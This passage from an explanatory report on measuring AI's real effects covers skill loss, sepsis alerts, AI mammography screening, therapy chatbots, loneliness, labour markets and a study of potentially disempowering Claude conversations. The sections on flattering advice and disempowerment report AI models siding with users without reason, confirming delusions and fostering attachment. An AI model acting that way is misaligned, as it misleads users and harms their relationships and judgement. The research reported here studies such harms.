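One reply is that people come to depend on the tool. Bastani and colleagues give the example of autopilot, which America's aviation regulator recommended that pilots use less so that they could still fly safely when it failed. The strength of this reply depends on how often the tool is unavailable and what happens then. Suppose a programmer who relies on AI does 95 jobs in 100 properly when she has it and 50 when she doesn't, while a colleague who never uses it does 75. She does worse than her colleague overall only if the AI is unavailable more than 44 per cent of the time ((95 − 75) ÷ (95 − 50)). Occasional outages are therefore a weak argument against relying on AI for ordinary office work, but a strong one in flying, where a single failure can kill everyone on board.

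The better reply is that people need the skill to check the AI's work. They can trust a calculator's long division without checking it, but they cannot easily predict an AI model's mistakes, because it can do one task well and fail at another that looks just like it. Suppose AI makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 programs. An engineer who understands the code might catch 8 of those errors, while one who never learned it might catch 3. People need this skill even if the AI is always available, which makes the fault-finding gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial more worrying than the gap in the total score.

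But people are not always good at checking. In the hotel-review experiment, people with AI advice were less accurate than the AI alone. Checking worked in the bird experiment because people knew something the AI did not. As models improve, there will probably be fewer tasks like the bird one, and engineers will rely more on other checks, such as automatic tests. The calculator argument will then become stronger for the tasks where this happens. It is weakest where AI still makes serious mistakes that a trained person would notice and nobody else is checking.

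For school pupils, however, the exam without AI is the right test, because they need one skill to learn the next. A pupil who never understood fractions will struggle to follow algebra, whether or not she has an AI tutor. And if understanding is good in itself, as most objective-list theories hold, she is worse off without it even if the tool never fails.

### What the trials miss

Most of these trials are short. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task, Bastani and colleagues held each exam in the same session as the practice, and even the wet-lab trial lasted only eight weeks. Skills develop over months and years, and in that time people might learn to use AI more wisely, or they might stop trying to work things out. Short trials with beginners also cannot show whether experts lose skills they already have, a question that doctors who use AI during colonoscopies have raised.

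Trials also leave out people who never use the AI. If a programmer finishes sooner but hands over code that is harder to follow, her colleagues lose some of the time she saves. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or how much they documented and tested it, differed when they used AI, but the trial mainly measured the time they spent. Researchers could capture more of these effects by randomly assigning whole teams or schools to use AI or not, then measuring everyone in them, including reviewers and teachers. Such trials need many more people, because 20 teams of ten give much less information than 200 people who work separately.

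The models tested are also out of date. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are far behind the best systems of late 2026, and many programmers now use agents that carry out whole tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because users have to think even less. Effect sizes measured in 2023 or 2025 may no longer apply. The finding that pupils learn less when AI gives them answers is likely to last longer, because it depends more on how people learn than on how good the model is.

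A comparison group without AI is also becoming harder to find. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check. Comparisons with people who don't have AI may soon be less useful to schools and employers too, if nearly everyone already has it. They can still learn from comparing versions of an AI system, as Bastani and colleagues did when they gave some pupils a version that provided answers and others one that provided hints.

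## Experiments on health and well-being

An AI system that predicts illness helps a patient only if the prediction changes the patient's treatment and the new treatment works. A system could predict perfectly who will die of an incurable disease without extending anyone's life. Medical researchers therefore measure a test's accuracy separately from its effect on patients.

### From prediction to patient

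Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it early with antibiotics. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, offers them a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the tool against 38,455 hospital stays. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the tool would have flagged 18 per cent of all stays, but only 843 of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis.

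Doctors gave antibiotics promptly in 660 of the 843 cases, so an alert could have sped up treatment in only 183. Finding these cases, a third of the total, could have been worthwhile if doctors had overlooked them.

In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, showed in the journal *NEJM AI* how a good accuracy figure can conceal this problem. They measured how often the tool gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. It did so 87 per cent of the time when they used scores from the whole hospital stay. When they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62 per cent. With only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it was 53 per cent, barely better than chance. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and drugs, and those orders go into the record that the tool uses, so some of its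 apparent ability to predict sepsis probably came from the doctors' own suspicions.

The Coalition for Health AI, an American association that writes guidance on medical AI, calls a system useful if it is valid, reliable and usable, and brings a tangible benefit to care. In *Bridging the Gap*, Salwei, Morse and colleagues explain how a hospital can plan for that. The hospital should start with the problem and decide what the person who receives a warning should do next. It may also need an "effector arm", meaning people with the time and means to respond. For example, a score that identifies deteriorating patients will probably do more good in a hospital with a rapid response team on duty day and night.

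These steps multiply:

patients helped = patients with the illness × share flagged × share not already treated × share whom staff then treat in time × share who gain from earlier treatment

At Michigan, the first three terms come to 183 patients. If staff would have acted in time for half of them, and earlier antibiotics would have made a real difference to one in ten of that half, the tool would have helped about nine patients while producing alerts in nearly 7,000 stays. By making sure that staff responded to every alert that mattered, the hospital could double the number of patients helped without improving the AI. The net-benefit formula for alarms would leave out most of this, because it gives full credit for flagging a patient whom doctors are already treating.

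Epic's tool had a better result at another hospital, MetroHealth in Cleveland, where Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients, published in 2022. For half of them, the alert went to the doctors and also to a pharmacist, who could follow up on the antibiotics. Those patients typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and typically spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 for the others. A buyer who had read only the accuracy study would have expected little from this trial. Epic has revised the tool since these studies, so none of the figures describes the current version.

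### Mammograms in Sweden

The largest trial of AI in breast screening is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, a system called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read those that scored 10, about 7 per cent, and one radiologist read the rest.

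For higher-risk mammograms, the system also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists looked at the images themselves before turning on the marks, and they made every final decision. They called back only 39 per cent of the women whose mammograms the system rated as extra-high risk, a group that made up 1.2 per cent of all mammograms.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the total counts.

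| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| – Larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The firmest result is the reduction in workload. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. But that reduction depends on how many radiologists normally read each mammogram, and in the United States it is usually one. The AI group needed 1.15 readings per woman (61,248 ÷ 53,043), so an American clinic that copied the Swedish method would do about 15 per cent more reading than now.

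The result on interval cancers is weaker than Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", suggests. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they narrowly succeeded. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, acknowledges in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was too small to show that AI was better.

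Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 73.8 per cent without AI and 80.5 per cent with it. They divide the cancers found at screening by those plus the interval cancers, which gives 262 ÷ (262 + 93) and 338 ÷ (338 + 82) respectively. But this measure also goes up when screening finds cancers that would never have troubled the woman. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery and anxiety without any benefit.

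Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next round. That leaves 65 more women with a diagnosis in the AI group (420 against 355), although random assignment had made the groups similar. The next screening would have found some of the extra cancers, so those women were diagnosed earlier, but other cancers might never have turned up. If AI mostly found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group in later rounds.

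The types of cancer give mixed evidence about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Twelve of those 23 were of the most aggressive grade and none were of the least aggressive, which is evidence against overdiagnosis. So is the rise from 6 to 16 in triple-negative cancers, which are hard to treat. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly.

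Springer Medicine reports that Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti, commenting on earlier results from the trial, asked whether the extra in situ cancers were harmless. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel instead thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit. The panel is probably right about most of them, though the low-grade invasive cancers leave room for doubt.

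Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". The rate is a much better proxy than accuracy on test slides, but it did not clearly change in this trial. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the researchers did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness, and tested only one AI system in one country. Deaths from breast cancer are rare in any two-year period and often come long after diagnosis, so a trial that measured them would need many more women or years.

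A newer trial, ScreenTrustMRI, uses an AI system's risk predictions to select women for an extra MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on women whose mammograms were clear but whom the system rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. All of these women had high scores, so the comparison is good evidence for scanning them. It does not show whether the AI system selects the right women better than a simpler rule would, such as scanning those with dense breasts.

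### A therapy chatbot and its waiting list

Patients use a therapy chatbot without a doctor in between, so a trial can measure its effect more directly. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a test of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College that draws on established methods of psychotherapy. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to use Therabot or join a waiting list. The main treatment lasted four weeks, and the researchers measured symptoms again after eight.

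According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent for depression, 31 per cent for anxiety and 19 per cent for eating concerns among people who used Therabot. These figures compare users' symptoms with their own symptoms at the start of the trial. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved without Therabot.

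After eight weeks, depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, had fallen by 7.9 points among people given Therabot and by 4.2 points among those on the waiting list. The effect of Therabot is the difference, 3.7 points, so more than half of the improvement would probably have happened without it. A reduction of 3.7 points is still valuable, but it is much smaller than a reader would infer from "51 per cent".

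The research team also monitored the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong. They caution that a chatbot without clinical oversight can be dangerous for someone in a crisis. A company that sold Therabot without supervision therefore could not rely on the trial's result.

Chatbots that offer cognitive behavioural therapy have had mixed results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials on depression with 1,301 people and found the chatbots lowered symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations. In eight trials on anxiety with 1,161 people, the effect was close to zero (0.03). The results on depression varied widely between trials, so the average is a poor predictor of how well any one product works.

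### Better than what?

A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it know they are getting nothing, while people with the chatbot expect to feel better, and that expectation alone can improve their questionnaire answers. In 2014, Toshi Furukawa and colleagues pooled trials of psychotherapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists did worse than people who simply received no treatment, perhaps because those waiting put off helping themselves until their turn came.

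Some researchers give the comparison group something to read or use. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes an early trial of a chatbot called Woebot in which students in the comparison group got only information. After two weeks, depression had fallen by about 0.44 standard deviations more in the Woebot group, but anxiety did not differ between the groups. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, divided 185 adults among a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and a group that only filled in questionnaires. Comparing against ChatGPT is useful now because many people who might buy a therapy app already have it. The choice of comparison group matters enough that Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and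 Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, have published a plan to review it across the field.

Ordinary care means whatever patients in a given place receive. Suppose depression scores fall by 8 points among patients who use a chatbot, 4 among those on a waiting list and 10 among those who see a therapist weekly. The first two numbers are close to the results of the Therabot trial, and the third is invented.

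| What patients would otherwise get | Fall without the chatbot | Fall with the chatbot | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place on a waiting list | 4 | 8 | 4 points better |
| Ordinary care where everyone sees a therapist | 10 | 8 | 2 points worse |
| Ordinary care where one in four sees a therapist | 5.5 | 8 | 2.5 points better on average |

The chatbot and the patients are the same in every row. In the last row, the chatbot is better on average, but a quarter of patients lose 2 points by giving up their therapist. The chatbot would be worse on average if more than two thirds of patients would otherwise have seen a therapist (10p + 4(1 − p) = 8 gives p = 2/3, where p is the share who would have seen one).

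Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher on the Therabot trial, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that for every available provider in the United States there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone. For most of them, a waiting list is a fair baseline or even a generous one. But the baseline can change once the chatbot is on sale. If an insurer stops paying for therapists because the chatbot is cheaper, patients who would have seen a therapist will get the chatbot instead, and a trial that compared the chatbot with a waiting list can't show whether they will be worse off.

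### Chatbots and loneliness

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their lives are not patients, and they use a general-purpose chatbot. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial with 981 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

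The differences between the randomised groups were small. Voice seemed at first to leave people slightly less lonely and less dependent than text did. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but if anything less dependent.

The most widely noticed finding was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, depended on it more, and spent less time with others. This is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the minimum. Heavy use may make people lonely, but loneliness may also lead people to use a chatbot more. The researchers could adjust for how lonely participants were at the start, but not for everything that happened afterwards, such as a break-up in the second week. The finding that the advantage of voice faded among heavy users calls for the same caution, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to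 heavy use.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one makes people more or less lonely. The results give Ruth, the widow who talks to her chatbot every evening, some guidance on whether to use voice or text, but very little on whether to subscribe.

Randomised trials with about 3,500 people came closer to her case. Hannah Rose Kirk, colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and others report them in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025). A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. Here the trait was relationship-seeking, meaning how far the model behaves as if it wants a bond with the user. Kirk and colleagues could raise or lower it like a dose while keeping the rest of the system much the same.

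People found a moderately relationship-seeking model the most appealing. They enjoyed it less over repeated conversations, but signs of attachment persisted or grew. The researchers found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. An evaluator who counted returning users would still have judged the model a success. If Ruth's case follows this pattern, her reluctance to give up the chatbot is poor evidence that it is good for her.

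The trials tested the feature that companion companies sell, and randomly assigned how much of it each participant received. They do not establish that a model with this feature harms people, and a few weeks of arranged conversations with volunteers may differ from years of use by someone who lives alone.

### Advice that flatters

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it agrees with users or approves of what they did without good reason. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which *Science* published in 2026. A 2025 preprint describes two of their experiments, with 1,604 people. In one, participants were randomly assigned to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that took their side or one that did not.

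People who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two models by user ratings would therefore pick the flattering one, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

Whether the flattering answers served people worse depends partly on who was at fault, because someone who was in the right may not owe an apology. But flattery moved people in the same direction whether or not they were at fault, and some of the harm falls on a friend or partner who never used the chatbot. The experiments measured people's intentions just after the conversation, which are still a proxy, and did not check how many of the quarrels ended.

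*People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI* (2025), by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 2,302 adults in Britain. Some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and three quarters of them later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with the model. Following advice is closer to an outcome than liking it, but people can follow advice without any lasting benefit.

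### Asking people later

Researchers mostly measure well-being with questionnaires that others have already tested. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), for a total between 5 and 35. They judge their lives by their own standards of a good life. The PERMA Profiler, which Julie Butler and Margaret Kern published in 2016, has 23 questions with answers from 0 to 10. It gives separate scores for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, and also includes questions about health, negative emotion, loneliness and overall happiness.

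The Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA questionnaire can give conflicting results for the same person. After a year with her chatbot, Ruth might go from 20 to 23 on the Satisfaction with Life Scale because her evenings are pleasant and she no longer expects much company. Over the same year, her PERMA score for relationships might drop from 7 to 4. An evaluator who used only the Satisfaction with Life Scale would call the chatbot beneficial. Both measures rely on what Ruth reports, so a careful study would also count her phone calls and choir practices.

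Developers usually just ask users to rate an answer as soon as it ends. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, August 2026) argues that this suits coding or summarising, where users can judge the result immediately, but not advice about their lives. Its example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a love interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the obvious conclusion that the person isn't interested, and ratings of single answers would not reveal the problem.

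Anderson and colleagues propose that companies follow up days or weeks later with users who opt in and ask how they are doing. The companies could use the two questionnaires and also ask about the particular decision, such as whether the user regrets it. Anderson and colleagues also want developers to train and test at least one widely available mode for long-term well-being. In this mode, users would choose whether the assistant should carry out their requests, think with them or challenge them.

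Proponents of following up with users acknowledge the objection that this is noisy and threatens privacy. They answer that companies already train on engagement, which also shapes people's lives without anyone checking how. This is a fair reply about noise but a less convincing one about privacy, because a user's regret about leaving her husband is more sensitive information than a record of her clicks.

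A follow-up can also mislead if the people who reply are not representative of all users. Suppose a chatbot leaves 60 of 100 users better off and 40 worse off. If 45 of the 60 reply but only 10 of the 40 do, 82 per cent of the replies will be favourable. Even if everyone replied, there would be no baseline like the waiting list in the Therabot trial.

Companies could address the missing baseline by randomly giving consenting users one of two versions of an assistant and asking both groups the same questions a month later. If scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale have a standard deviation of about 6 points, roughly 560 replies per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point difference. A company with millions of users could collect that many replies far more easily than a university could. The experiment would show which version is better for people, but not whether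 either is better than no chatbot.

Anderson and colleagues would also let companies train models on the answers once researchers have validated them. Because a well-being score is a risky training target, companies would then need to keep some measures out of training and use them only for checking.

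## Evidence from AI in everyday use

Slow effects, rare effects and effects on people who never use the AI system are hard to detect in trials. Researchers can look for them in records that people and organisations produce anyway, such as chat logs, medical files and payrolls, which can cover millions of people over several years. These records can also reveal effects on non-users, such as graduates whom companies no longer hire because AI does the junior work. Their main weakness is that the AI was not randomly assigned. People who choose to use it usually differ from people who don't, and researchers can easily mistake those differences for effects of the AI.

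### Comparing people who chose AI with people who didn't

A confounder is something that affects both whether people use AI and how things turn out for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) contains an example from 2,135 collections of AI software. Programmers propose a change to shared code in a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews before the project accepts it. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. But the gap disappeared when the study weighted its figures by contributor, so it was probably due more to differences between the contributors who used AI and those who didn't than to the effect of AI itself.

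Suppose Ana submits 90 changes written with AI and 10 written by hand, and colleagues review half of each kind. Ben submits 10 with AI and 90 by hand, and colleagues review 90 per cent of each kind. In total, colleagues review 54 of the 100 AI changes (45 + 9) and 86 of the 100 handwritten ones (5 + 81). The gap is 32 percentage points, even though using AI makes no difference to how often colleagues review either person's work.

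One remedy is to compare the same people before and after they start using AI. Suppose half the claims checkers at an insurance company adopt an AI assistant in January.

| Claims checked per week | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Others | 40 | 47 | +7 |

In the second year, the adopters are 13 claims ahead of the others, but they were already 10 ahead before they had the assistant. The before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 10. That is also too high, because the others improved by 7 without AI, perhaps because the company simplified its forms. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts their improvement:

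effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before) = 10 − 7 = 3

This is right only if the adopters would also have improved by 7 without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the two groups improved at the same rate in earlier years. If the adopters had always gained 10 a year and the others 7, the assistant probably did nothing. The method also fails if AI affects the comparison group. For example, if the adopters take the easy claims and leave the hard ones to their colleagues, the colleagues slow down and the assistant looks better than it is.

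The code-review study shows why the earlier figures matter. In early 2024, before any AI agents were detectable in its data, colleagues reviewed only about half of the pull requests from the heaviest automators ("fleet operators") and about 80 per cent of everyone else's. The agents therefore cannot have caused that 30-point gap. But the fleet operators' rate later fell below 30 per cent, while the rate for changes made without AI stayed at about 80 per cent. It is much harder to attribute that further drop of more than 20 points to the kind of people fleet operators are.

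### Conversations that could mislead people

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

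A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, leaving 110,233 conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. Anthropic reports the rates of severe cases.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
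| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those on software.

These rates depend on how accurately Claude rated the conversations. As a check, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude's rating matched the person's exactly 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every case that wasn't severe.

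Rare events are also easy to overcount. A rate of 1 in 1,300 comes to about 1,150 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated as severe just one in 200 of the conversations it read, about half of those 1,150 would be false alarms, and a check on 50 conversations cannot rule that out. The method can also undercount, because the first model discarded about 12 per cent of the moderate and severe cases in a test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

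In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user's messages showed signs that they had adopted a false belief, and some of these users went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600, the messages suggested that the user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot.

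Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Users who still held a false belief would not know to mark Claude down for it.

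People who seek agreement may also be generous raters, so these ratings alone don't show that users prefer to be misled. But people also rated the flattering model higher in the randomised experiments on flattery. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a strong case against using ratings to decide whether a chatbot's personal advice is beneficial.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could have happened without Claude becoming more harmful. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are of this kind and 40 are complaints about Claude's mistakes. If better models cut the complaints to 10, 70 rated conversations remain, and the share rises from 5 to about 7 per cent even though there are still 5 conversations of this kind.

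The study also lacks a baseline. Someone who asks Claude whether her partner is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend, who might have agreed with her just as readily. Because Sharma and colleagues looked only for risks, a conversation in which Claude corrects a dangerous false belief is rated "none", the same as one about a recipe.

### What incident reports leave out

Doctors, journalists and incident databases record individual cases in which AI appears to have caused harm, such as users who developed delusions during long exchanges with a chatbot. These reports can reveal a kind of harm that nobody thought to test for, and the details can show how it happened. One well-documented case may be enough to show that a system fails to meet a minimum standard.

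Incident reports cannot show how common a harm is unless someone also counts how much the system is used. If one chatbot has 40 reported incidents and 20 million users, and another has 10 reported incidents and 1 million users, the second has five times as many reports per user. Even then, the comparison is fair only if people report the same share of incidents for both, and they probably report a larger share when a product is in the news.

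Some incidents would have happened without AI. Suppose 1 in 5,000 adults has a first episode of psychosis each year. If a chatbot has 100 million adult users, about 20,000 of them would have a first episode each year even if the chatbot caused none. To find out whether it adds to that number, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

Nobody files an incident report when a chatbot persuades a frightened man to see a doctor in time, so an evaluator who has only a list of failures cannot calculate the net benefit. A study like Sharma and colleagues' is better because it counts all the conversations. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. To calculate the net benefit, they would also need to count the conversations that helped people.

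### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Losing a skill matters more when people still have to work without the AI tool. For example, doctors who use AI to find growths during colonoscopies must find them themselves whenever it is off.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the examination date determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in the three months before the change and the three months after.

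| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4 |
| Afterwards, with AI off | 648 | 22.4 |
| Afterwards, with AI on | 734 | 25.3 |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

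But this before-and-after comparison had no control group of centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been seeing patients with fewer adenomas or working faster, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

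The patients in the later group were somewhat younger, and adenomas are much less common in people under 60. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust fully for why patients came, because the reason was not recorded for more than a third of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

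The last row of the table strengthens this objection. In earlier trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points on average. In this study, doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before they ever used it, although the difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only been less attentive when the AI was off, their rate with AI on should have been higher than before. A change in the patients would have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

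The study is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that doctors lost skill. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose skill, and a lapse of attention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the effect on patients may be smaller than the main figure suggests. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, calls that study's results a reassuring signal.

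If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, many trials have exaggerated its benefit. After AI was introduced, the detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than in those without it, but 3.1 points lower than in colonoscopies before AI arrived. Researchers could find out which comparison is fair by tracking detection rates at similar hospitals without AI over the same months and subtracting the change there from the change at the hospitals with AI.

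### Jobs and pay

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked detailed Danish records of people's earnings and working hours to surveys of workers' chatbot use. According to their research summary, the surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that are highly exposed to AI, and the records ran until December 2024.

Using difference-in-differences, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. *Large language models, small labor market effects*, an earlier account of the same research, reports the same result even for workers who said they had gained a lot from AI. Some of them may have overestimated the time they saved, as METR's developers did. Others may have saved time and spent it on new tasks, in which case the benefit would have gone to their employers or customers.

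Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't cannot detect an effect that both groups share. If AI reduced demand for all marketing workers, pay would fall in both groups, and the difference between them could still be zero. The records also end before companies began to use today's AI agents.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compare occupations instead of users. Using payroll data on millions of American workers up to June 2026, they find no sign that AI has caused widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. This does not mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. For example, if employment in the less exposed occupations had grown from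 100 to 110, a 19 per cent gap would put employment in the most exposed ones at about 89.

Other economists have suggested different causes. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), David Deming of Harvard points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. The New York Fed has found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* notes that only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI as late as September 2023, when graduates had already been doing worse for years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less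 likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

A weak job market for all young people cannot explain the gap, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare young workers with one another. Any other explanation has to involve something that hit the occupations exposed to AI harder. Remote work and interest rates could both have done that. Programming, for example, is exposed to AI, easy to do from home, and common in companies that depend on investors. In the first version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the pattern remained when they left out technology firms and jobs suited to remote work.

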